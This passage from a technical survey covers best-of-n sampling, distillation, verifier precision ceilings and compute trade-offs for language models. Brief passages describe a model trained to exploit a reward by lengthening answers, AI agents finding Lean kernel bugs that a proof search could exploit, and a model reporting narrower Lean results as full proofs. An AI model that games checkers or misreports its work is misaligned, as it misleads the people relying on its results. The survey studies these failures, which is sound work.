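which is 18.2 for n = 8. This objective alone has a loophole, since a model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Fine-tuning on the winners at the same time closes the loophole.

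In tests on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some models trained with BoNBoN beat the reference model about 85 percent of the time, against a theoretical 89 percent for best-of-8. Other training methods with comparable win rates sometimes nearly doubled the average length of answers. The same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows how well a model can imitate selection but can't reveal overoptimization.

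Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, distil best-of-n repeatedly. The model learns to match the best-of-n distribution of an anchor, which is a copy of the model. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes this anchor as a moving average of the model's weights. As the anchor improves, so does the target. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the starting model, while further rounds can go beyond it. Each further round also applies more selection against the same scorer. Eight rounds of best-of-4, each distilled perfectly, would overoptimize as much as best-of-65,536, so the number of rounds needs a cap just as n does.

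### Using selection after training

Developers can also train the model first and then apply best-of-n, but ordinary reinforcement learning may reduce the benefit of selection. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-n quality at large n after training on automatically checked answers.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem in a single draw. With 16 independent draws and a perfect scorer, it succeeds 99.7 percent of the time. If training produces a model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, its single-draw success rate is twice as high, but extra draws don't improve it.

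One remedy is to train for the best score among several answers instead of the average score. *The Best of N Worlds* did this successfully on coding tasks. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared this kind of training with distillation on MATH problems, using the small model Gemma 2B. Distillation, which fine-tuned the model on its own best-of-16 answers, improved its later best-of-n accuracy, but reinforcement learning that directly optimized best-of-n performance improved it more. Training for the best score encourages the model to mix its most promising answers with more varied ones.

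*InfAlign* (2024) takes a third approach and transforms the reward before training to suit the selection method. It first calibrates each reward against other answers to the same prompt. With 100 answers per prompt, calibration took about 29 percent of total training time.

### What each method costs

Best-of-n needs no training run for the policy, but every prompt requires n − 1 extra answers and n scores. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute once, after which the policy generates only one answer per prompt. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers, and scoring an answer takes a tenth as much as generating it. Best-of-16 then adds the compute of generating 16.6 answers per prompt, so training uses less compute overall after about 600,000 prompts. Against best-of-4, training uses less after about 2.9 million prompts.

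*HyperAlign* (2026) reports measured total times for image generation, although the methods it compares adjust each image as it forms rather than selecting among finished ones. Two such methods took 66 and 83 hours for 1,000 prompts. HyperAlign, which trains a second network to make the adjustments, took 8.83 hours, including 8 hours of training. At those rates, its total time is lower than that of the faster method after about 120 prompts. Other training methods in the comparison needed up to 216 hours of training, so the break-even point varies widely.

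With distillation, only the training prompts need n samples each. BoNBoN's summarization test used eight summaries for each of 14,764 prompts, or about 118,000 in total. Running best-of-8 for users generates seven extra summaries per request, so it would produce that many extra summaries after about 17,000 requests. This comparison excludes the compute used for fine-tuning.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, while a trained policy needs another training run. Best-of-n also works when a provider offers answers but no access to the weights. If an audit finds that quality falls above n = 16, an operator can lower n the same day, whereas undoing excessive training requires an earlier checkpoint or a new run.

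## How wrong acceptances cap the accuracy of repeated sampling

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, accuracy on any single task levels off at a precision ceiling as n grows. This ceiling is often well below 100 percent and depends on the verifier's error rates and the task's difficulty.

### Deriving the ceiling

Take a task that the reference policy solves with probability p in a single draw. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. Each draw can end in three ways:

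- The answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = tp.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
- The verifier rejects the answer, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose the program stops at the first acceptance. It returns a correct answer on draw k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 answers and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ · a. Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to n gives

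accuracy = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The bracket is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of n draws, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The ratio a/s, the probability that an accepted answer is correct, doesn't depend on n, so it is the precision ceiling.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for the other acceptance rule, a random choice among the accepted answers.

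The table uses p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so a = 0.18, s = 0.26 and the ceiling is 69 percent.

| n | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 31% | 0% |

In every row, 69 percent of the returned answers are correct. More draws leave fewer tasks without an answer, but the added answers are correct at the same rate. By n = 15, accuracy is within one percentage point of the ceiling.

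### What raises the ceiling

The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) · t/f.

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and acceptance multiplies them by 9, which gives 9 to 4. A verifier's value for repeated sampling therefore depends on the ratio t/f, and harder tasks need a higher ratio. The next table gives the ceiling for t = 0.9.

| Solve rate p | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = one in a million |
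|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 99% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand is excellent for tasks with high solve rates but nearly useless for tasks with very low ones. People want to draw thousands of answers for the tasks with very low solve rates.

Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, unless the verifier never accepts wrong ones (f = 0), in which case extra draws make up for the rejections. If the verifier in the example accepted 45 percent of correct answers instead of 90, the ceiling would fall from 69 to 53 percent.

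A low ceiling is hard to notice at small n. Iyengar proves that wrong acceptances reduce accuracy by at most n · f(1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same t and never accepts a wrong answer. With f = 0.1 percent, the loss at n = 10 is at most one percentage point, even on the task whose ceiling is 8 percent.

The average value of f isn't enough to calculate the ceiling for a whole benchmark, because wrong acceptances lower it less when they are concentrated on a few tasks. Suppose every task has p = 0.2 and t = 0.9. If f is 10 percent on every task, the ceiling is 69 percent. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer on one task in ten and none on the others, the average f is still 10 percent, but the ceiling is 92 percent.

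### Why the false share rises with n

On a single task, the share of accepted answers that are wrong does not change with n. Across tasks of mixed difficulty, that share rises with n, because easy tasks get an accepted answer early and later draws go to the hard tasks, where accepted answers are more often wrong.

Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.02, with t = 1 and f = 0.1 for both. In the last column of the table, a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0.

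| n | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | False share | Net score per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 6% | 53% | 13% | 35.1 |
| 2 | 49% | 10% | 41% | 17% | 38.7 |
| 3 | 51% | 14% | 35% | 22% | 36.9 |
| 10 | 55% | 31% | 14% | 36% | 23.9 |
| Unlimited | 57% | 43% | 0% | 43% | 14.5 |

The share of right answers keeps rising as n grows, but the net score peaks at n = 2. After one rejection, only 17 percent of the unfinished tasks are easy. A second draw gives a right answer 15 percent of the time and a wrong one 8 percent of the time, so it raises the net score. After two rejections, only 4 percent are easy. A third draw gives a right answer 5 percent of the time and a wrong one 9 percent of the time, so it lowers the net score.

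This peak occurs only when tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks were equally hard, every draw on an unfinished task would have the same expected value, so the best policy would be either to keep drawing or never to start.

### Unit tests as verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few unit tests that come with each task as the verifier. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed the much larger set of tests that other researchers had already written for the same task, in HumanEval+ or MBPP+.

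They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model, all at temperature 0.8. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna-7B and CodeGen, to GPT-4o. They dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. The verifier therefore never rejects a correct program, so t = 1.

For each model, the study estimated how often a program that passes the original tests is correct. The average of this rate over tasks is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited draws. Weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and some could not match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy with any number of draws.

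Whether a weaker model can match a stronger one through repeated sampling depends on the tests as well as the model. Suppose the stronger model solves 90 percent of tasks in one attempt, and each of the weaker model's attempts has a 50 percent chance of being correct on every task (p = 0.5). If the tests accept all correct solutions (t = 1) and 20 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.2), the weaker model's accuracy can't exceed 83 percent, however many samples it draws. Lowering f to 0.1 raises that ceiling to 91 percent, which is enough to catch up.

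Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 remaining MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks.

The estimates are least certain for the weakest models. Cohere's Command Light produced no passing program on a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks, even with 1,000 attempts at each. The accuracy of accepted programs cannot be estimated on tasks where there are none, so Stroebl and colleagues also give bounds that count all such tasks as solved or all as failed.

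Ten wrong programs, picked at random and inspected by hand, had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. This bug passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one.

Wrong programs that passed the tests were also less readable than correct ones. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments, and the wrong programs from every model broke each rule more often. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since hard tasks produce more wrong acceptances and may also lead to messier code.

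### The best n when wrong answers cost something

To find the best number of draws, n, Stroebl and colleagues took 200 programs per HumanEval task and shuffled their order 1,000 times. For each n, an ordering scored 1 point if the first accepted program among its first n was correct, lost a fixed number of points if that program was wrong, and scored zero if none of the n was accepted. They set the loss at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points and deducted nothing for the number of draws.

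With a loss of 4 points, the best n was at most 5 for all four models plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the loss is large enough, the best n is zero, meaning it is better not to use the model at all.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the false share rose steeply with n. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best n was much higher when wrong answers carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference between models.

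They also built a two-level model like the one in the table above. To match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they made 58 percent of tasks easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest hard, with p = 0.13. They set t = 1 and f = 0.25. With these values, the best n depends on the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Best n |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
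| 10 | 0 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.6, there is no finite best n, because even a draw on a hard task gains more than it loses. The low values of n in the study therefore depend on the size of this penalty, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real application. A hidden bug in security software may do far more harm than a correct program does good, while a wrong draft that a programmer will review anyway may do very little harm.

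### Limits of the study and newer evidence

The experiments cover only short coding tasks with tests written by people. In practice, good tests seldom exist in advance, and a model may have to write them. Such tests could also reject correct programs, a possibility these experiments exclude. Stroebl and colleagues did not test other prompts, more varied sampling or revising a program after it passes. They did not check whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training.

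The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the list of those that can't match GPT-4o is mainly of historical interest. But for any pair of models and any test suite, repeated sampling can't make the weaker model match the stronger one's single-sample accuracy if that accuracy is above the weaker model's ceiling.

Iyengar's study extends the evidence to harder programs and other kinds of verifier. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against the few public tests that come with each problem and then against the full test suites. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few, so the average f would be a poor guide to the ceiling on accuracy.

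Language-model judges were much less reliable. On 500 MATH problems, eight judges accepted an average of 93 percent of correct answers and 51 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, if the model solves a problem half the time, an accepted answer is correct only 65 percent of the time. The judges also often made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, which limits how much repeated judging can help.

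### Two error measures that move in opposite directions

Iyengar also reports a result that seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. On HumanEval, stronger models' wrong programs passed the original tests more often than weaker models' did. The rate was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B and 31 percent for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between this rate and single-sample accuracy was 0.97. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

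Both results can be true because they are for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the proportion of accepted programs that are wrong (the false share), while Iyengar measured the proportion of wrong programs that the tests accept (the false acceptance rate). Both papers use the term "false positive rate". Iyengar describes the finding as a replication, but the study reuses the HumanEval and MBPP programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, so it is a new measurement on the same data rather than an independent check.

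The table combines Iyengar's two acceptance rates with invented solve rates of 10 and 90 percent, for 1,000 programs from each model.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| False acceptance rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| False share | 12% | 3% |

The stronger model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker model's, but it writes far fewer of them and many more correct ones, so the programs accepted from it are more likely to be correct.

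The acceptance rate is probably higher because a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle. For example, a program that mishandles only an empty list can pass a short test suite that would catch an immediate crash.

Someone deciding whether to trust an accepted answer needs to know the false share. The false acceptance rate helps predict it, but the rate must be measured on the model that will write the answers. In the example, applying the weaker model's rate of 1.5 percent to the stronger model would predict a false share of 0.2 percent instead of 3 percent. For graded scorers, Iyengar found that the stronger model's wrong answers were no longer accepted more often than the weaker model's once the acceptance threshold was adjusted for each model. That adjustment isn't possible with a fixed set of tests, which has no threshold to adjust.

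### Coverage without a good selector

The case for drawing thousands of answers rests largely on coverage. Brown and colleagues measured it on five sets of tasks, with up to 10,000 answers per problem, and found that it often kept rising over the whole range. On CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed

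exp(−A / nᴮ),

where A and B are positive constants fitted to each curve. Some curves, such as that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs, did not follow it closely.

Mixed difficulty also slows the growth of coverage. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27 percent of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96 percent coverage. The measured solve rates give only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

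On word problems, which had no automatic check, selection fell far behind coverage. Majority voting, choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score, and voting weighted by those scores all levelled off around 100 samples. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples, and the reward model wasn't accurate enough to identify it.

Such answers might have been correct by luck, in which case no verifier could have recognized them from the reasoning. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with the right final number and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90 percent of them. On the hardest problems, which the model solved at most 10 percent of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions. Three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. A better verifier would therefore have had valid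 reasoning to recognize, at least on these fairly easy problems.

### When the tests themselves are faulty

On programming tasks, Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to check whether each attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Five attempts from DeepSeek also solved more issues than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

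These figures count every program that passes the tests as correct. If the same tests select and grade the answer, f is zero by definition and no ceiling can appear. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about their own benchmarks, where the gap was visible only because they graded with a larger test suite.

Brown and colleagues also found that for 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the same patch could pass the tests on one run and fail on the next. Repeated sampling makes this worse, because every attempt is another chance of a lucky pass. If each attempt at an issue has a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 250 attempts passes is 92 percent. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without these issues, but the remaining issues could still have tests that accept the same wrong patch every time.

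The CodeContests tests had the opposite fault and rejected some correct solutions. Of 122 problems with Python reference solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as zero where the number must be positive. Such tests understate coverage, and they lower t in a system that uses them to select answers.

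### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. When f is near zero, the accuracy ceiling is near 100 percent even for very low solve rates, and almost every gain in coverage becomes a gain in accuracy. On 130 competition problems stated in Lean, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3 models solved more with many attempts than GPT-4o did with one.

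A much larger example came on 20 November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean source code. The code was 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could check by hand.

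Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof about a day later. They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*, describes how the proof met each one:

1. The formal statement has to match the intended theorem. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts had reviewed many times.
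2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained identical proof files.
3. Nothing in the code may quietly change a definition or add an assumption. Two separate tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of the statement that relied only on Mathlib.
4. The result must not depend on a bug in Lean. Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes.

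None of these tests requires any trust in Alpöge, in Claude or in the way they searched for the proof.

The fourth test matters because f is not exactly zero. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, has had bugs that could let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on such bugs and notes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept could also find one. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one formally proved consistent, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

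A wrong or incomplete statement is harder to guard against, because a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. Buzzard looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper.

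If the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, repeated sampling increases the risk of accepting a proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. Weakened statements are usually easier to prove, so among thousands of attempts, those that contain one are more likely to pass. Each one that passes is a wrong acceptance, however reliable the kernel is. If one attempt in 10,000 proves the intended theorem and another one in 10,000 passes with a weakened statement, repeated sampling can reach at most 50 percent accuracy.

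The remedy is to settle the formal statement before sampling starts. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this when using language models to check statistics papers in Lean. The system compares each formal statement with the paper before attempting a proof, then confirms afterwards that the statement hasn't changed. Without these safeguards, the same language model working with Lean reported some results as proved when it had proved only a narrower version.

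## Dividing a budget between samples and checks

Drawing more answers can't lift accuracy above the precision ceiling, but checking each answer more carefully can raise it. If one check takes r times as much compute as writing an answer, n answers with k checks each take as much compute as n(1 + rk) unchecked answers.

In the earlier task, the solve rate is 20 percent, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If three checks are independent and the majority decides, they accept 97.2 percent of correct answers and 2.8 percent of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling from 69 to 90 percent. But if a check uses as much of the budget as generating an answer (r = 1), each answer with three checks uses twice as much as an answer with one.

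| Budget, in answers | Accuracy with one check each | Accuracy with three checks each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% (n = 2) | 19% (n = 1) |
| 8 | 48% (n = 4) | 35% (n = 2) |
| 16 | 63% (n = 8) | 56% (n = 4) |
| 32 | 69% (n = 16) | 77% (n = 8) |
| 64 | 69% (n = 32) | 88% (n = 16) |

With a small budget, drawing more answers is better than checking each one more than once. Extra checks are worthwhile only when there are already enough answers to come close to the best result possible with one check per answer.

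*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossover on 128 MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and a fine-tuned copy checked each one up to 32 times. Checking matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute for the checks was included, checking needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to match its results, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 percent.

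They recommend increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks. In the version Iyengar tested, a budget 16 times as large covers 4.9 times as many solutions and 2.9 times as many checks on each. A lower r moves the crossover to smaller budgets. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) accordingly finds that verifiers that output a score directly are more practical under realistic budgets than those that write out their reasoning.

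### When repeated checks backfire

Real checks are not independent, because a wrong answer that looks plausible to one judge often looks plausible to the next. Let q be the share of judge calls that accept a particular answer. A majority of three calls accepts it with probability q²(3 − 2q), which is 84 percent when q is 75 percent and 16 percent when q is 25 percent. More calls move these probabilities closer to 100 percent and zero, so majority voting reinforces the more common verdict even when it is wrong.

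Write Tₖ and Fₖ for the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. The ratio Tₖ/Fₖ replaces t/f in the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Compared with a single call, k calls therefore lower the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In Iyengar's example, the solve rate p is 0.4. Of the wrong answers, 60 percent pass 75 percent of calls and the rest pass 5 percent, so a single call accepts 47 percent of wrong answers and a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60 percent. If 90 percent of correct answers always pass and the rest never pass, voting leaves T at 90 percent and the ceiling falls from 56 to 50 percent. If every correct answer instead passes 60 percent of calls, voting raises T from 60 to 100 percent, and the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 percent even though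 the vote accepts more wrong answers than a single call does.

Iyengar tested real judges using stored verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each simulated call drew one judge's verdict at random. On the MATH-500 problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. It lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of the problems and changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

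On GPQA's science questions, most judges rejected more of the wrong answers. Nine calls reduced false acceptances by 25% and increased true acceptances by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points at n = 4, 3.3 at n = 16 and 4.8 at n = 64.

Those gains are measured at equal numbers of answers, without counting the eight extra calls on each. When Iyengar counted each call as using as much of the budget as writing an answer, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best available split on GPQA, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it, so the best number of calls was usually in between.

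No judge checked the same answer twice, so the experiment measures disagreement between judges. It also treats each verdict as a yes or no. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve verification on long agent tasks, which in turn improves best-of-n selection. Repeating a yes-or-no question is therefore only one way to use compute for checking, and it may not be the best.

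### How strict a threshold

When a verifier gives scores, its operator can choose the score an answer must reach to be accepted. A stricter threshold raises the highest accuracy that more sampling can reach, but it also rejects more correct answers, and with few attempts there may be no others to replace them. In the invented example below, the solve rate is 30 percent. The lenient threshold accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, while the strict threshold accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones.

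| n | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| 16 | 30% | 45% | 71% |

At n = 1, a filter can only lower the number of problems solved, because no other sample can replace a rejected one. Iyengar tested this on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct without running the patch. Submitting one unfiltered patch per issue resolved 32.5 percent of the issues. Requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 cut the rate to 25.1 percent, because the filter discarded nearly a quarter of the correct patches. Iyengar's planning method left single attempts unfiltered, set a low threshold for two attempts, and set a higher one for four or more.

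These rates count a wrong patch and a missing patch as equally bad. If a wrong patch does damage, filtering a single attempt may still be worthwhile, even though fewer issues get resolved.

### Highest score or first acceptance

With a graded verifier, one can also skip the threshold and return the highest-scoring answer. The ceiling then depends on precision at the top of the score range instead of average precision among all accepted answers. On SWE-bench Verified, for n = 2 and above, this rule did better than every threshold Iyengar tried, and at n = 16 it was 4.4 points ahead of the best one. Part of the advantage comes from always submitting a patch, since a threshold sometimes rejects them all.

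*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the accuracy of both rules from the verifier's ROC curve, which gives the true acceptance rate T(f) at each false acceptance rate f as the threshold loosens. For a single prompt, this curve and the solve rate fully determine the accuracy.

Drawing until an answer passes reaches the precision ceiling for the chosen threshold. For best-of-n, pick a wrong answer and suppose that a share f of wrong answers score higher. Another draw scores lower with probability

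ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f)).

The wrong answer wins if all n − 1 other draws score lower. Averaging over f and counting all n draws gives

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) · ∫₀¹ ψ(f)ⁿ⁻¹ df.

As the threshold tightens or n grows, both rules approach the same limit, mp/(mp + 1 − p), where m is the slope of the curve at its strict end. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100 percent.

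The gain from n = 1 to n = 2 depends instead on the area A under the whole curve, which is the verifier's ranking accuracy, and equals 2p(1 − p)(A − 1/2). Two verifiers can therefore perform equally well at n = 2 but differently at larger n. In the example below, p = 0.4 and both verifiers have a ranking accuracy of 80 percent. Verifier A gives high scores to 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, but can't tell correct from wrong within that group. Verifier B scores 60 percent of correct answers above everything else, but can't tell the remaining correct answers from wrong ones.

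| n | Best-of-n with verifier A | Best-of-n with verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 67% | 74% |
| 16 | 73% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 73% | 100% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, results at small n can't predict the limit as n grows. In their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B answering GSM8K questions, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low compute and differed only at higher compute.

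They also prove that if the curve is concave, drawing until the first acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Concavity means that higher scores always indicate a higher chance of being correct, and it ensures that best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. In the example, verifier A with a threshold reaches its 73 percent limit after an average of 2.3 draws, while best-of-4 reaches only 67 percent. Tests on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets showed the same advantage at low compute, but it disappeared at higher compute.

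This is compatible with the SWE-bench result. Iyengar gave both rules the same maximum n, although the threshold rule could often have stopped sooner, whereas Dorner and colleagues matched the rules on the average number of draws they used. First acceptance suits systems that can wait for one attempt before starting another. Best-of-n can run all its attempts at once, and the number of attempts is fixed in advance.

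### Combining weak verifiers

Using several different verifiers can improve the error curve itself. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges, using correct labels for only about one percent of the questions. It works in four steps:

1. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and turn each into a vote to accept or reject. The labelled questions help set the thresholds.
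2. Drop verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, taking into account how many answers are correct overall.
3. Estimate each verifier's true and false acceptance rates from its agreement with the others.
4. Calculate the probability that each answer is correct from all the votes, and return the answer with the highest probability.

The third step needs no further labels. If verifiers i and j make independent mistakes, both accept an answer with probability

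p·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ,

where t and f are their acceptance rates and p is the share of correct answers. The left-hand side of this relation, how often the two verifiers accept together, is directly observable. With many verifiers there are far more pairs than unknown rates, so Weaver looks for the rates that best fit all the observed agreements.

In the fourth step, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and three verifiers check the answer. The first (t = 90 percent, f = 30 percent) and second (t = 60 percent, f = 20 percent) accept it, and each triples the odds. The third (t = 80 percent, f = 40 percent) rejects it, which divides the odds by three. The final odds are 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance that the answer is correct.

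With 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 93.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500 and 72.1 percent on GPQA. Majority voting reached 83.0 and 47.4 percent. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 75.4 percent on MATH-500, less than the 78.0 percent from taking the first answer.

Iyengar used Weaver's released scores to choose the answer with the highest combined score. On MATH-500, this gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy for n from 4 to 64, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. But on GPQA it gave about 43 percent, which was below the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call and no better than taking the first answer.

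Iyengar doesn't explain the gap from the original 72.1 percent, but the released scores may lack some of Weaver's tuning. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, GPQA accuracy fell to 52.0 percent when they used a default threshold of 0.5, and also when they kept all the verifiers. Another weakness is that Weaver assumes its verifiers are independent. If several accept a wrong answer for the same reason, Weaver counts that reason several times and overestimates the probability that the answer is correct.

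Running 33 verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. This model kept 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97 percent. A team with a fixed type of task could train such a model once, after checking that the combined score works on its own questions.

### Mixing models

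Part of the budget can go to answers from a second model. With a perfect verifier, whether this helps depends much more on how the second model does on the tasks the first one fails than on its average accuracy. Suppose model A solves half the tasks 60 percent of the time per draw and the other half 1 percent of the time. Model B solves A's easy tasks 1 percent of the time and A's hard tasks 30 percent of the time. Ten draws from A solve 55 percent of the tasks, while five from each model solve 92 percent.

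If models A and B solve a task with probabilities a and b per draw, A fails it n times with probability w = (1 − a)ⁿ. In general, moving some draws from A to B raises coverage exactly when w·log(1 − b), averaged over tasks, is lower than the average of w·log(1 − a).

Real models complement each other far less. On 128 MATH problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, and both models solved the same 38 problems less than 5 percent of the time. Mixing the models gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points predicted by treating their failures as independent. Agents share failures too. On 67 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, more than 95 percent of 175 submitted systems failed, and on 26 of those issues, all of them failed.

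With an imperfect verifier, the false acceptance rate also needs measuring separately for each model.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

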